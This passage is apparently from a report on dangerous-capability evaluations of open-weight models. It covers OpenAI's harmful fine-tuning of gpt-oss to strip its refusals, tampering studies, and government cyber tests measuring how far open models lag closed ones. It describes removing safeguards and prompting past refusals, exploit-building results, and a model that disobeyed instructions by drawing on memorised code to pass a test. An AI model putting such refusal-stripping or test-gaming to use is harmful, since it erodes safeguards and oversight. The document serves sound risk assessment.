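| Refusals removed, web browsing, extra biology training | 75.7 | 71.5 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 68.7 | 74.4 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
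| Kimi K2 | 74.6 | 66.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 67.8 | 76.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, web browsing | 76.9 | 72.0 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | 63 (80th percentile), 80 (consensus) | about 20 | 42 (median), 54 (consensus) | 36.4 (80th percentile) |

The fully trained model had extensive knowledge but was poor at finding mistakes. It scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, compared with 42% for the median expert, even though OpenAI had given it extra training in spotting errors in procedures. Experiments often fail and novices need to know why, so a model that finds the fault only about a quarter of the time isn't much help to them.

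o3 was clearly better at both error-finding tests, by 11 points and 6.5 points. The two models were about level on the others. (The paper's text puts the fine-tuned model one point ahead of o3 on tacit knowledge, but its scores by model put o3 one point ahead. Nothing hangs on it.)

gpt-oss had a small lead over other open-weight models and was clearly ahead only on TroubleshootingBench. R1 and Qwen3 scored higher on the long-form questions, although Wallace and colleagues treated those differences as noise. Kimi K2 came within about a point of gpt-oss on tacit knowledge. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to what open-weight models could do in biology, without substantially advancing the frontier.

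In the rows for gpt-oss, removing the refusals accounts for most of the change on the long-form questions. The extra biology training added 4.6 points on those questions but only 0.3 on tacit knowledge, where the version with a web browser scored 8.4 points higher than the one without. Asking the model the same question many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its tacit-knowledge score. So a good part of the "worst case" came from a tool, and anyone who downloads a model can connect it to better tools later.

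### SecureBio's tests

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests with OpenAI. Three of them covered working with dangerous pathogens, general molecular biology, and rare expertise that only a few specialists have. These are the percentages that Wallace and colleagues report:

| Model | Human pathogens | Molecular biology | Rare expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
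| gpt-oss-120b, refusals removed | 48.7 | 47.9 | 42.0 |
| With web browsing | 54.2 | 48.5 | 49.6 |
| With web browsing and extra biology training | 53.6 | 48.8 | 47.9 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 44.1 | 43.0 | 26.7 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 50.6 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| o3, refusals removed, web browsing | 49.0 | 47.5 | 54.8 |

OpenAI used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial research tool that appears to run on R1 with web access, to estimate what a rival open-weight model could do with a browser. Across SecureBio's tests, the altered versions of gpt-oss scored about as well as o3 on average and about three to five points higher than R1 with browsing.

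SecureBio also tested the models on longer design tasks and had people probe them by hand. According to OpenAI's model card, the fine-tuned model fell short of o3 in reliability and depth in this work. These tests usefully supplement the question sets, because someone relying on a model for a long project needs it to be right many times in a row.

The fourth test asked about faults in virology experiments. With only its refusals removed, gpt-oss scored 42.2%. With a browser and the extra biology training, it scored 36.4%. The test had only 101 questions, so the six-point drop could easily be chance. Still, the version with the most harmful training did not score highest on this test or on the rare-expertise questions. An attacker can keep several versions of a model and use whichever works best for each task. Developers should therefore take the highest score from any version on each test,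 instead of choosing one version to represent the worst case.

### The hacking tests

OpenAI trained the hacking version on 264 capture-the-flag exercises and tested it on a separate set written for professionals. It counted an exercise as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. The fine-tuned model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. Other methods of drawing out more ability added at most four points.

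The harder tests required the model to plan and carry out a multi-stage attack on each of five simulated networks. Every model scored zero without help. Wallace and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, but they expected a security professional to complete all five networks and most of the exercises. They considered poor results more informative than good ones, because a model that fails in simulations lacks skills it would need for an attack on its own, whereas one that does well may still fail against real systems.

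The training that raised biology scores did little for hacking. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. The browser didn't help either, because the model didn't use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools, or giving up on promising approaches too early, and had little to do with knowledge of hacking.

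This explanation makes the scores less reassuring, because developers work hardest to fix general failings like these, for reasons unrelated to hacking. A new open-weight model that manages its time well could be much better at hacking without any harmful training.

More attempts can also make up for weak skills. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. That many failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention, but an attacker can search published code for flaws on a private machine without that risk.

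### Were the comparisons fair?

OpenAI tested the rival models largely as they came, without fine-tuning them for harm, though it used prompts that got past their refusals on the long-form questions. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that this underestimates what an attacker could do with the models. SecureBio's tests give some idea of the size of the error. R1 scored 26.7% on rare expertise by itself, while the Perplexity tool scored 43.1%.

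This bias makes gpt-oss look further ahead of its rivals than it was, so it tends to overstate any risk added by releasing the model. The total risk is still unknown, because the results don't show how dangerous the most capable open-weight model of mid-2025 would have been after the same fine-tuning.

The baseline also changed during the work. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with R1. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, too late for SecureBio's tests, and OpenAI relies on them in its model card to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological capabilities of open-weight models. If OpenAI had finished a little sooner, the same model would have looked like a bigger advance. This release decision is an example of the drifting baseline described in the previous section, and Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk too.

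The comparison with o3 has a different problem, which is that OpenAI removed o3's refusals for the biology tests. The company reasoned that an attacker might get the same help from the hosted version by tricking it or by splitting a harmful request into innocent parts. But if o3's safeguards stopped most attackers, those people could not already use o3's full ability, and an open-weight model nearly as good would give them more than the comparison suggests.

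One outside reviewer proposed a comparison that would score a closed model's refusals as zero. OpenAI declined, saying that its closed models hardly ever refused the test questions, apart from the long-form ones, so the change would reveal little. That is a fair answer for these tests, but their main limitation is that they cannot measure how much protection a closed model's refusals give against somebody trying to make a weapon. Most of the questions are harmless stand-ins for the steps at which an attack tends to fail, so a closed model has no reason to refuse them.

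### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to criticise the method before the release. They saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data and results from a trial run on another OpenAI model, o4-mini. They also had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers had called urgent.

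METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six as urgent. In METR's account, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. METR's own table adds up to eight:

| Type of recommendation | Adopted | Made |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out more of the model's ability | 5 | 7 |
| Further tests | 2 | 6 |
| Other information | 1 | 3 |
| Safeguards | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 17 |

The outside reviews led to some substantial changes, including the creation of TroubleshootingBench. METR asked for further checks on ProtocolQA, an earlier version of which had overestimated performance. OpenAI fixed the test and retested all the models. It also gave gpt-oss the extra training in finding errors, specified the attacker it assumed, and separated refusals from failures of ability.

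OpenAI would consider only recommendations from METR's review that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether releasing the weights was wise. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval for what METR published. METR says it did not change its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to how the published paper differed from an earlier draft. That reference concerned the one urgent recommendation that METR considers only partly addressed.

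METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High, for example which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI first replied that it judges all the evidence together. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not reveal what they were, how it chose them or when it set them.

The missing criteria matter for gpt-oss because its classification depends on them. OpenAI publishes some of the expert scores that it uses as indicators, such as the 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but outsiders don't know how it combines the indicators. The fine-tuned model easily beat the experts on the long-form questions, scored between the two expert scores on tacit knowledge, and scored below the experts on both error-finding tests. It would have been rated High if a model only had to beat experts on one test, but not if it had to beat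 them on all four.

Comparing gpt-oss with o3 doesn't settle the matter, because the same question applies to o3. The reassuring argument is that gpt-oss is weaker than o3 and that o3 is below High. But METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert scores in three of OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, with ProtocolQA the exception. The claim that o3 is below High may therefore rest largely on how OpenAI interprets ProtocolQA's 108 questions about faulty procedures. One outside recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that removing it would leave a major gap.

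OpenAI's threshold may well be sensible, but a developer that keeps its criteria private can change them after seeing the results without anyone outside knowing. METR would prefer published thresholds that stay the same from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update their thresholds regularly and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before any test that uses them. Showing them only to outside reviewers would suit a model near a dangerous capability threshold, because the reviewers could hold the developer to its own rule without telling misusers which scores to look for.

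### How well one attack predicts the worst

A fine-tuning test is only as good as the attack. If the testers choose their settings badly, a dangerous model can look harmless.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, some of which had special defences, and measured both how unsafe and how useful each altered model was. It tried a range of settings for each combination of attack and model, which matters because a defence that survives one attempt may have been attacked with the wrong settings. Most of the defences added during safety training failed.

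A study like this can show that safety training is easy to undo. It provides less evidence about how good at biology a determined group could make a model, because that takes specialist data and a much larger training effort. The gpt-oss experiments remain unusual in testing this. Several months later, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

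They also list reasons why current tampering tests may miss the worst case. Researchers have concentrated on fine-tuning, but people can also merge two models, compress a model, or train it on another model's answers. The choice of training data makes a large difference. Simple changes sometimes make a model perform much better than its developer advertised, and nobody understands well when that will happen. Testing every combination would cost too much, and no existing set of tests covers them all.

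It is also unclear how much resistance to fine-tuning is worth having. Some models withstand thousands of steps, but Casper and colleagues point out that this many steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. They also consider it an open question whether collecting the right data is a more serious obstacle for an attacker.

Without a shared standard, developers can choose an attack that happens to fail on their model. Casper and colleagues worry that this will reward superficial safeguards. A fixed, published set of attacks would make results comparable, but developers could train against it, so testers would probably need to keep some attacks unpublished. Developers also need to make a serious attempt, because malicious fine-tuning could fail simply from too little effort. OpenAI used its best training system on gpt-oss and, after the outside reviews, checked its settings with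 internal specialists.

Developers of closed models can give outside testers a helpful-only version without publishing anything. SecureBio had one for its 2026 tests of an OpenAI model, described in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. Testing a helpful-only version corresponds to the first part of malicious fine-tuning. It covers the risk that users will get around a hosted model's refusals, but not the capabilities that someone with the weights could add through further training.

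### A lower bound that ages

Malicious fine-tuning gives a lower bound on the worst harm a model could enable. If testers can make a model dangerous, other people can too, but a failed attempt shows only that one team did not succeed with the data, tools and time it had.

Failure by a strong team is still some evidence that others would fail too. OpenAI had better training methods than nearly any attacker and knew the model better than anyone, so few people were likely to do much better with gpt-oss in the autumn of 2025. Wallace and colleagues list several things that might have helped: more varied data, software built for the task, other models working alongside, and restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the training data. However, cutting back on biology data seems to have made little difference to gpt-oss's scores. Their hacking exercises included no real, previously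 unknown flaws.

The bound becomes less useful over time. The weights of gpt-oss-120b will never change, but fine-tuning gets cheaper, and stronger models can produce better training material or take over the steps that gpt-oss does badly. The browser raised the model's tacit-knowledge score by more than eight points in 2025, and nobody knows how much the tools of 2027 will add. A developer who wants a test result to stay valid for a few years should therefore ask for a wide gap between the fine-tuned model's score and the threshold, and that gap should at least exceed the gain from the last tool the testers tried.

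The comparison models are also out of date. In 2025, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's five simulated networks unaided. By spring 2026, two closed models had finished a 32-step simulated attack on a company, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in two. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports these results from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, reports that a later OpenAI model succeeded every time in one set of network attack exercises, although not against fully hardened targets.

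These tests differ from OpenAI's, so the scores aren't exactly comparable, but they show that "weaker than o3" is no longer an informative description of a new open-weight model. The gpt-oss study supports only a decision made in August 2025 about one model. A developer with a stronger model has to repeat the work, and so far there are no results from a model near the threshold to compare with. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might reach High if progress continued at the same pace, and said that releasing such models safely would probably require new methods.

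## Government tests that compare open and closed models

OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm as an experiment before anyone else had the weights. Few developers publish such experiments, so governments have started testing open-weight models themselves. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both published detailed results. Their main finding is usually the capability lag, which is the time between a closed model's release and the release of an open-weight model that matches it on a given test. Defenders can use the lag as a rough estimate of how long they have to prepare.

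### Testing without the developer's help

An agency can use the hosted version of a model like any other customer, or download the weights and run them on its own machines. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on cloud servers it controlled, without sending any questions to Z.ai's service. It used a compressed version of the weights, apparently the one Z.ai offers its own customers. To check that neither the compression nor its own settings had weakened the model, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two tests.

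When a government agency runs a private copy of a model, the developer cannot change the model partway through testing or see the agency's unpublished questions, which it could otherwise log and train on. But if the agency can download the weights, anyone else can too. The agency also needs a lot of hardware to run the model. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended set-up for it uses at least 64 AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

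Testing closed models takes more cooperation from developers than testing open ones. Filters around a hosted model block many hacking requests, and only the developer can switch them off. CAISI could test a Chinese open-weight model without asking anyone, but to compare it with closed models, it depended on American companies for versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with those filters disabled.

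### The days between hosted release and open weights

If a developer offers a hosted version first, an agency can test the model before the weights are public. Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July 2026 and said the weights would follow by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. The two agencies had a week to test the model, which left four days for anyone to act on the results before the weights were due. TechInformed reports that Moonshot then published the weights.

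A week was quick compared with CAISI's earlier assessments. Its assessment of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, came out 36 days after the weights did, and its assessment of GLM-5.2 took 22 days. But the agencies could run only some of their tests on Kimi K3 because of how Moonshot hosted it. UK AISI planned to run its usual, more thorough set once it could download the model, which would be too late to affect the release.

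Z.ai allowed slightly longer for GLM-5.3. It announced the model on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks because of the model's hacking ability, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). @IT reports that the research firm RedMonk finds the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights is growing across the industry, though increasingly for commercial reasons. Testers gain time either way, but companies can drop a commercial delay when it no longer suits their business.

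### Turning scores into months

Each test has its own scale, so CAISI needs a way to combine them. It uses item response theory, which exam designers developed to work out how able each student is and how hard each question is from the same set of results. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as questions. Each model gets a single number for ability, *a*, and each task a single number for difficulty, *d*. If *p* is the chance that the model solves the task, then

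*p* / (1 − *p*) = 10^((*a* − *d*) / 400).

The left side is the odds of success, the chance of solving the task divided by the chance of failing. A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty has even odds, and every extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds by ten. CAISI searches for the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results.

When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that April, it gave the model 800 points, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 999 points and GPT-5.5 1,260 points. GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek was 460 points, and 10^(460/400) is about 14, so its odds on any task should be 14 times as good. Opus 4.6 was 199 points ahead, which makes its odds about three times as good. What that means in practice depends on the task:

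| DeepSeek V4 Pro's chance of solving a task | Opus 4.6's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% |

Open-weight and closed models score almost the same on easy tasks, so a test that is too easy will make an open-weight model seem to have caught up.

CAISI measures how far an open model lags behind closed ones by finding when the best closed models reached the same ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

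The method assumes that a model with a higher score is better at everything, which isn't quite true. DeepSeek V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests. But it scored well below Opus on capture-the-flag hacking exercises (32% against 46%) and on PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language (44% against 60%). The 32% is partly an estimate, because CAISI ran only some of the exercises. Hacking counted for one-fifth of the overall score, so the eight-month lag mostly measures general ability. CAISI fits a separate scale to compare hacking.

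The choice of tests matters even more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, its model looked level with closed models only two months old. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, and two of them used private questions. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar split, with open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train for a public test, or train on web pages that contain its answers. Private tests are probably the better guide to how well a model will handle problems it has not seen.

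### UK AISI and CAISI on DeepSeek and GLM

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that these models trailed the frontier in hacking by 4 to 7 months. The institute's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

The evaluation used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest 18 suited people with little security experience, and the hardest 8 called for more than ten years of it. Each model had five attempts at every task. The second was a set of simulated networks in which the model had to plan and carry out a whole attack. The main one, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI thinks a human expert would need around 20 hours to complete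 it. Each model attempted it ten times.

This table shows which closed model each open-weight model matched and how much older the closed model was:

| Test | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months | Opus 4.5, 5 months |
| UK AISI, The Last Ones | Opus 4.5, just under 7 months | Below Sonnet 4.5, over 7 months |
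| CAISI, hacking scale | Opus 4.6, 4 months | – |
| CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2, 6 months | GPT-5, 8 months |

The two agencies agree closely about GLM-5.2's hacking. DeepSeek's result on the simulated network doesn't fit UK AISI's headline range. The model did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had not been the best closed model even when it was new. UK AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has few networks and many short tasks, but a real attack is more like the network test than the short tasks. A model can stall on the network because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan, and the results don't show which.

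In February 2026, OpenAI for the first time treated a model as High in cybersecurity. By June, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which did about as well as February's best closed models on short hacking tasks.

At list prices, a full attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

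CAISI's individual scores show how far GLM-5.2 still was from the strongest closed models:

| Model | ExploitBench | Capture-the-flag exercises |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. CAISI gave the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the fix for the flaw, and the model built the most powerful attack it could. The score is the share of 16 milestones that the model reached across all the flaws. These range from triggering a crash to running any code the attacker chooses, so a model can score 21% without completing any attack.

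CAISI's report of 8 July gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, but the page about Kimi K3 that the two agencies published a fortnight later gives it 24%. The difference is larger than CAISI's stated margin of error, and neither document explains it. The order of the models is the same with either score, but the discrepancy suggests that differences of two or three points between separate rounds of testing mean little, even when the agency and the test are the same.

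### The tests of Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 had passed GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the best American models:

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model gained full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |

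(The 76% and GLM-5.2's zero come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which reports figures from the agencies' charts.)

Full code execution lets an attacker take over the target, so it is somewhat reassuring that Kimi K3 achieved it on none of the 41 flaws. But a model with a 5% chance of success on each flaw would still fail on all 41 about one time in eight. Kimi K3 probably can't achieve full code execution often, but the test doesn't show that it never could.

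Kimi K3 also completed all 32 steps of The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. One success in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. The agencies concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it a way in. The test's simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and an attack route that its designers had deliberately built in. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop any of this work.

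Irregular, the security company that later tested GPT-6 Astra, examined Kimi K3 separately and ran the weights itself. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes three sets of tests. Kimi K3 solved several short technical challenges. It also became the first open-weight model to complete a scenario on CyScenarioBench, which tests long attacks with many dependent stages, whereas GLM-5.2 had usually stalled early. It solved nothing on FrontierCyber, which requires finding flaws in real systems. Irregular knew of no model that had scored above zero on CyScenarioBench by the end of 2025. Closed models first did so early in 2026, so Kimi K3 was only months behind.

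In both sets of tests, Kimi K3 had the knowledge for many attacks but could seldom finish a long one. This is surprising because its general scores were close to those of the best closed models. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 on answers from Anthropic's models, as the US science adviser Michael Kratsios alleged. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those answers would have taught it little about exploits. Clark, in *Import AI 465*, suspected instead that Moonshot had tuned the model to popular benchmarks. Either explanation would mean that general test scores overstated Kimi K3's hacking ability. The first would also mean that filters on closed models limit the hacking skills that open-weight models learn from them, a useful side effect if confirmed.

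### Is the gap closing?

UK AISI thinks the lag in hacking has narrowed. CAISI describes a fairly steady American lead of about eight months across all subjects. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured a general lag of three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called this a slight widening.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the three organisations measured different things. UK AISI's figure covers hacking, while those from CAISI and Epoch AI cover general ability. CAISI compares Chinese models with American ones, and Epoch AI compares open models with closed ones. The gap narrowed on UK AISI's tests, but its 2026 range is based on two open-weight models and overlaps with its 2025 range, so much of the narrowing could be due to which models happened to be released.

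Estimates also depend on the day. Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer who works on language models, tracked open-weight releases from May 2024 to December 2026 on one fixed version of a general index. Raschka counted the days between the publication of a model's weights and the first public closed model that had scored as well:

| Open-weight model | Lag when the weights came out |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 days |
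| DeepSeek R1 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 days |

These figures show no steady trend. The lag also grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind by 3 December. Studies that measure the lag on release day will therefore report shorter lags than studies that average over the months between releases.

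Raschka and CAISI compare open-weight models with publicly available closed models. A comparison that leaves out models restricted to selected customers, such as Mythos Preview, understates how far open-weight models lag behind the most capable closed models.

If progress speeds up, the gap in ability can grow even when the lag in months stays constant. agentlab-fun's *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises a study that measured hacking ability by how long a task would take a human expert. The study found that Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the best closed models. Among models released since 2024, the length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled every 5.7 months, so GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the best closed models could. At the study's slower pace for the whole period since 2019, one doubling every 9.8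 months, the same lag would have meant tasks two-thirds as long. Faster progress makes each month of lag more useful to defenders, but it also means the next dangerous model arrives sooner.

### How the tests can underestimate a model

Both agencies tested the models more or less as released. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the open-weight models' full ability, and says this probably led it to underestimate them slightly. CAISI found that merely omitting a short instruction from Z.ai about how to set out answers lowered GLM-5.2's mathematics scores by 5 to 10%. Neither agency fine-tuned the models for hacking, which OpenAI had done with gpt-oss and anyone with the weights could do.

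Limits on computing can matter much more. Agencies cap the number of tokens, or short pieces of words, that a model may process. The time-horizon researchers let GPT-5.3-Codex use up to 10 million tokens to retry the tasks it had failed, and the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. UK AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens for each attempt at a short task. It also tried 50 million with a larger set of tasks, and found that each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. So a low limit can greatly understate how dangerous a model is and still give the right lag between open and closed models, because it holds back both.

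CAISI did not remove the models' trained refusals, so its tests may have missed abilities that an attacker could uncover by removing those refusals. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's hacking scores. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked, which have no stated criminal purpose. UK AISI encountered a few refusals from DeepSeek V4 Pro and got past them easily.

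Another weakness of the estimate for Kimi K3 is that CAISI placed the model on its hacking scale using only ExploitBench, which tests models on flaws in a single piece of browser software. A model that is unusually good or bad at attacking browsers would get a misleading score for hacking as a whole.

Other errors can overstate a model's ability. In October 2026, Irregular tested whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws that testers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Someone who remembers the original code can spot a planted change without understanding why it is dangerous. The model repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. Irregular had seen closed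 models rely on memory too, so this error may also partly cancel out when open and closed models are compared.

The measured lag between open and closed models is more reliable than the scores used to calculate it, because many errors affect both models' scores and cancel in the comparison. But whether a model has crossed a capability threshold depends on its absolute ability, and errors in measuring that don't cancel.

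### The lag as a forecast

If open-weight models reliably follow closed ones, the lag between them predicts when a given ability will become available to everyone. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which appeared the same month, are a good test of this pattern. UK AISI said the two closed models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen, and warned that its lag estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would make similar jumps.

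One simple forecast adds the usual lag between closed and open-weight models to April. A more cautious one assumes that open-weight models follow the long-run trend and can't jump ahead of it, so it also adds the number of months by which the closed model was ahead of the trend. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in hacking, with a range of 3 to 13, and GPT-5.5 two to three months ahead.

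| Assumption | Open-weight match for Mythos Preview | Open-weight match for GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI's lag in 2026, 4 to 7 months | August to November 2026 | August to November 2026 |
| UK AISI's lag in 2025, 6 to 10 months | October 2026 to February 2027 | October 2026 to February 2027 |
| CAISI's general lag, 8 months | December 2026 | December 2026 |
| 4 to 7 months behind the trend, with no jump | March to June 2027 | October 2026 to February 2027 |

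Kimi K3, released just before the earliest of these dates, scored 32% on ExploitBench, below the 40.7% that CAISI had measured for GPT-5.5 and far below Mythos Preview's 57.2%. On Raschka's general index, however, it lagged by 95 days, so it had already matched a closed model from late April. Open-weight models caught up in general ability about a month before any of them could plausibly be said to have caught up in hacking.

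Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in late August, less than five months after Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 did almost as well as Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The shortest forecast was right on this test, with GLM-5.3 arriving near the early end of the forecast range.

CAISI's parent agency also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American systems in hacking, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months on an index that combines many hacking tests. A lag of that length in August points back to January or February, before the April jump, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not caught up with either April model.

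Epoch AI's broader index is better evidence about hacking in general, since ExploitBench covers only one program. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai also knew ExploitBench well and published its own score on it. Outside benchmarks, Kumari reports that GLM-5.3, working with Anthropic's researchers, found previously unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from two published flaws for $20.40, with 20 minutes of a person's attention.

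Researchers at Epoch AI had GLM-5.3 study security fixes for Firefox that were public but had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to build working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These results show that an open-weight model could do expert security work on browsers by autumn 2026, whether or not GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview overall.

GLM-5.3 was weaker on long attacks. It completed three of Irregular's 13 scenarios at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open-weight model. GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical test. The forecast seems to have held for building exploits, where open-weight models matched the April models within the predicted time, but by October they had not clearly matched them across hacking as a whole.

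Kimi K3.1 Pro was the strongest open-weight model in general ability at the start of December, but it doesn't settle the question because Moonshot deliberately reduced its hacking ability. A bolder forecast, in Dborin's *Prediction*, was wrong. It extended the shrinking gap on a general index until the gap reached zero on 3 December 2026, but on that day Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index and the best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. A trend in the lag is much less dependable than the lag itself, because one or two strong closed releases can reverse the trend.

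Defenders may have somewhat more time than the lag suggests, because few people can run the largest models at home. On the general index that Mozilla used in September 2026, the best open-weight model that fits on one server scored 10 points below the best overall, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below. The need for powerful hardware protects more against hobbyists than against criminals with money, who can rent the hardware or use one of the many companies that host open-weight models.

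OpenAI rated Astra Critical in September 2026. If open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months, an equivalent would arrive between January and April 2027. The cautious method would give a later date if Astra was another jump ahead of the trend. But GLM-5.3 reached Mythos Preview's level on ExploitBench in less than five months, so defenders would be unwise to count on the extra time.

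## Biological capability: question sets and trials with people

A hacking test can come close to a real attack, because a simulated network runs the same kind of software that companies use, and a model that takes it over has done most of what an attacker would do. Biology has no such test. A person would have to spend weeks in a laboratory acting on a model's answer before it could harm anyone, and no simulation can show whether that person would contaminate the samples or misread a result.

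The lag figures for hacking don't apply to biology. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail by 4 to 7 months covers only hacking, as does the joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI and CAISI. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 used two sets of general science questions, some of them about biology, but no test of dangerous biological ability. A model's hacking ability is also an unsafe guide to its ability in biology. Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models in general ability but well behind them in hacking, and another model could just as easily be unusually good at biology.

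### What the question sets measure

Testers mostly rely on question sets. One of the best known, the Virology Capabilities Test, covers practical problems in virology experiments. Each question has 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker must identify all the true ones. Guessing rarely works, since someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right once in 16 tries and a ten-statement question once in 1,024. Expert virologists scored 22%, and the leading model of early 2025 did better than 94% of experts on questions in their own specialities, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026).

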